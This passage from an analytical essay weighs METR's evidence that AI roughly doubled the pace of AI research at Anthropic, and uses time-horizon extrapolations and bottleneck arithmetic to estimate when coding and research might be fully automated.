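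The staff polls could in principle help distinguish them. The Indian Express reports that the twelvefold gain was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the polls imply a gain of more than 15% per point. If it is eight points ahead, they imply the same 9% as before. But the polls are very weak evidence of a twelvefold gain, and they are no better as evidence that the gain rose from sixfold to twelvefold.

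METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the study. Before the study, a large acceleration would have surprised METR, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Most of the project's staff changed their minds because of what METR observed at Anthropic, which suggests that the unpublished evidence is stronger than what was published.

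Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and considers what would follow if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that even Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

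Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. How quickly such an extrapolation speeds up depends on how much progress is needed to double the pace again. If every doubling needs two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the next one takes a year, because the pace has already doubled. The one after that takes six months and the third takes three, so the pace would become infinite within two years. If the next doubling needs two years' worth but each later one needs twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year. Progress still speeds up enormously, but the pace never becomes infinite. METR measured only one doubling, which isn't enough to tell which pattern is right.

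### From time horizons to a date for takeoff

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model connects time horizons to these feedback loops. It extrapolates the horizon on software tasks to the length AI would need to do all the coding at an AI company, and allows each doubling to be easier than the last. In the model, automated coding then speeds up research, but people still choose which experiments to run, so the next stage depends on how quickly AI's research judgement improves. Takeoff accelerates sharply once AI can supply that judgement too.

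The horizon required for full coding automation is very uncertain. The table below shows how much this requirement matters. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses a four-month doubling time, along with the earlier assumption that each doubling may take 10% less time than the one before. It illustrates the method and doesn't reproduce the group's figures.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait at a constant 4 months each | Wait if each takes 10% less |
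|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 26 months |

The necessary horizon, in the table's first column, depends on how far engineers can divide the work. It may be near the top if they can split almost all coding into pieces that take a week or less, or near the bottom if a large codebase requires someone who has understood it for years. The arguments about handovers and continual learning therefore also affect which row to choose.

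The group's forecast that AI will become able to take over AI research in 2027 assumes that developers don't deliberately slow down. That assumption could matter a lot, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown in September. In 2025, AI's boost to research was behind the schedule in the group's AI 2027 scenario, but Zvi now puts METR's finding several months ahead of that schedule. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

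Todd's extrapolation is bolder than it looks. In Anthropic's ratings, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. The first quarter of the work probably included the parts that were easiest to specify and check. We can't tell from a curve through those points how hard it will be to automate choosing a research question, or noticing that an experiment is testing the wrong thing.

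### What a doubling implies about the lag

People at Anthropic still direct the research. Staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working entirely alone, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. A doubling under these conditions is not evidence against a lag on long tasks, because it could happen even if agents never managed a project longer than a day, as long as people kept splitting up the work.

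The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how much of the research people may still be doing. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in computing power, and that growth has continued at the same pace. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, progress from research has to be 2.8 times as fast. AI could achieve that by doing almost instantly the work that used to take 64% of researchers' hours, with people still doing the other 36%. If the returns to research are diminishing, AI would have to take over more than 64%.

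The doubling counts against the idea that takeoff can't begin until agents can handle long projects, which is one reason to think the lag important. METR's evidence is incomplete and comes from one company, but even the lower figure of 1.3 times would mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development while people were still running the projects. Faster research could then lead sooner to agents that can handle long projects.

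This is much weaker evidence about how far AI research can speed up, because the hours that people still work set the limit. Breaking projects into smaller tasks more effectively and improving AI's judgement on short tasks can each remove some of those hours. The remaining work would require someone to stay with a project for weeks, and the pace of research would then be limited by how far AI's ability at long tasks lags behind its ability at short ones.
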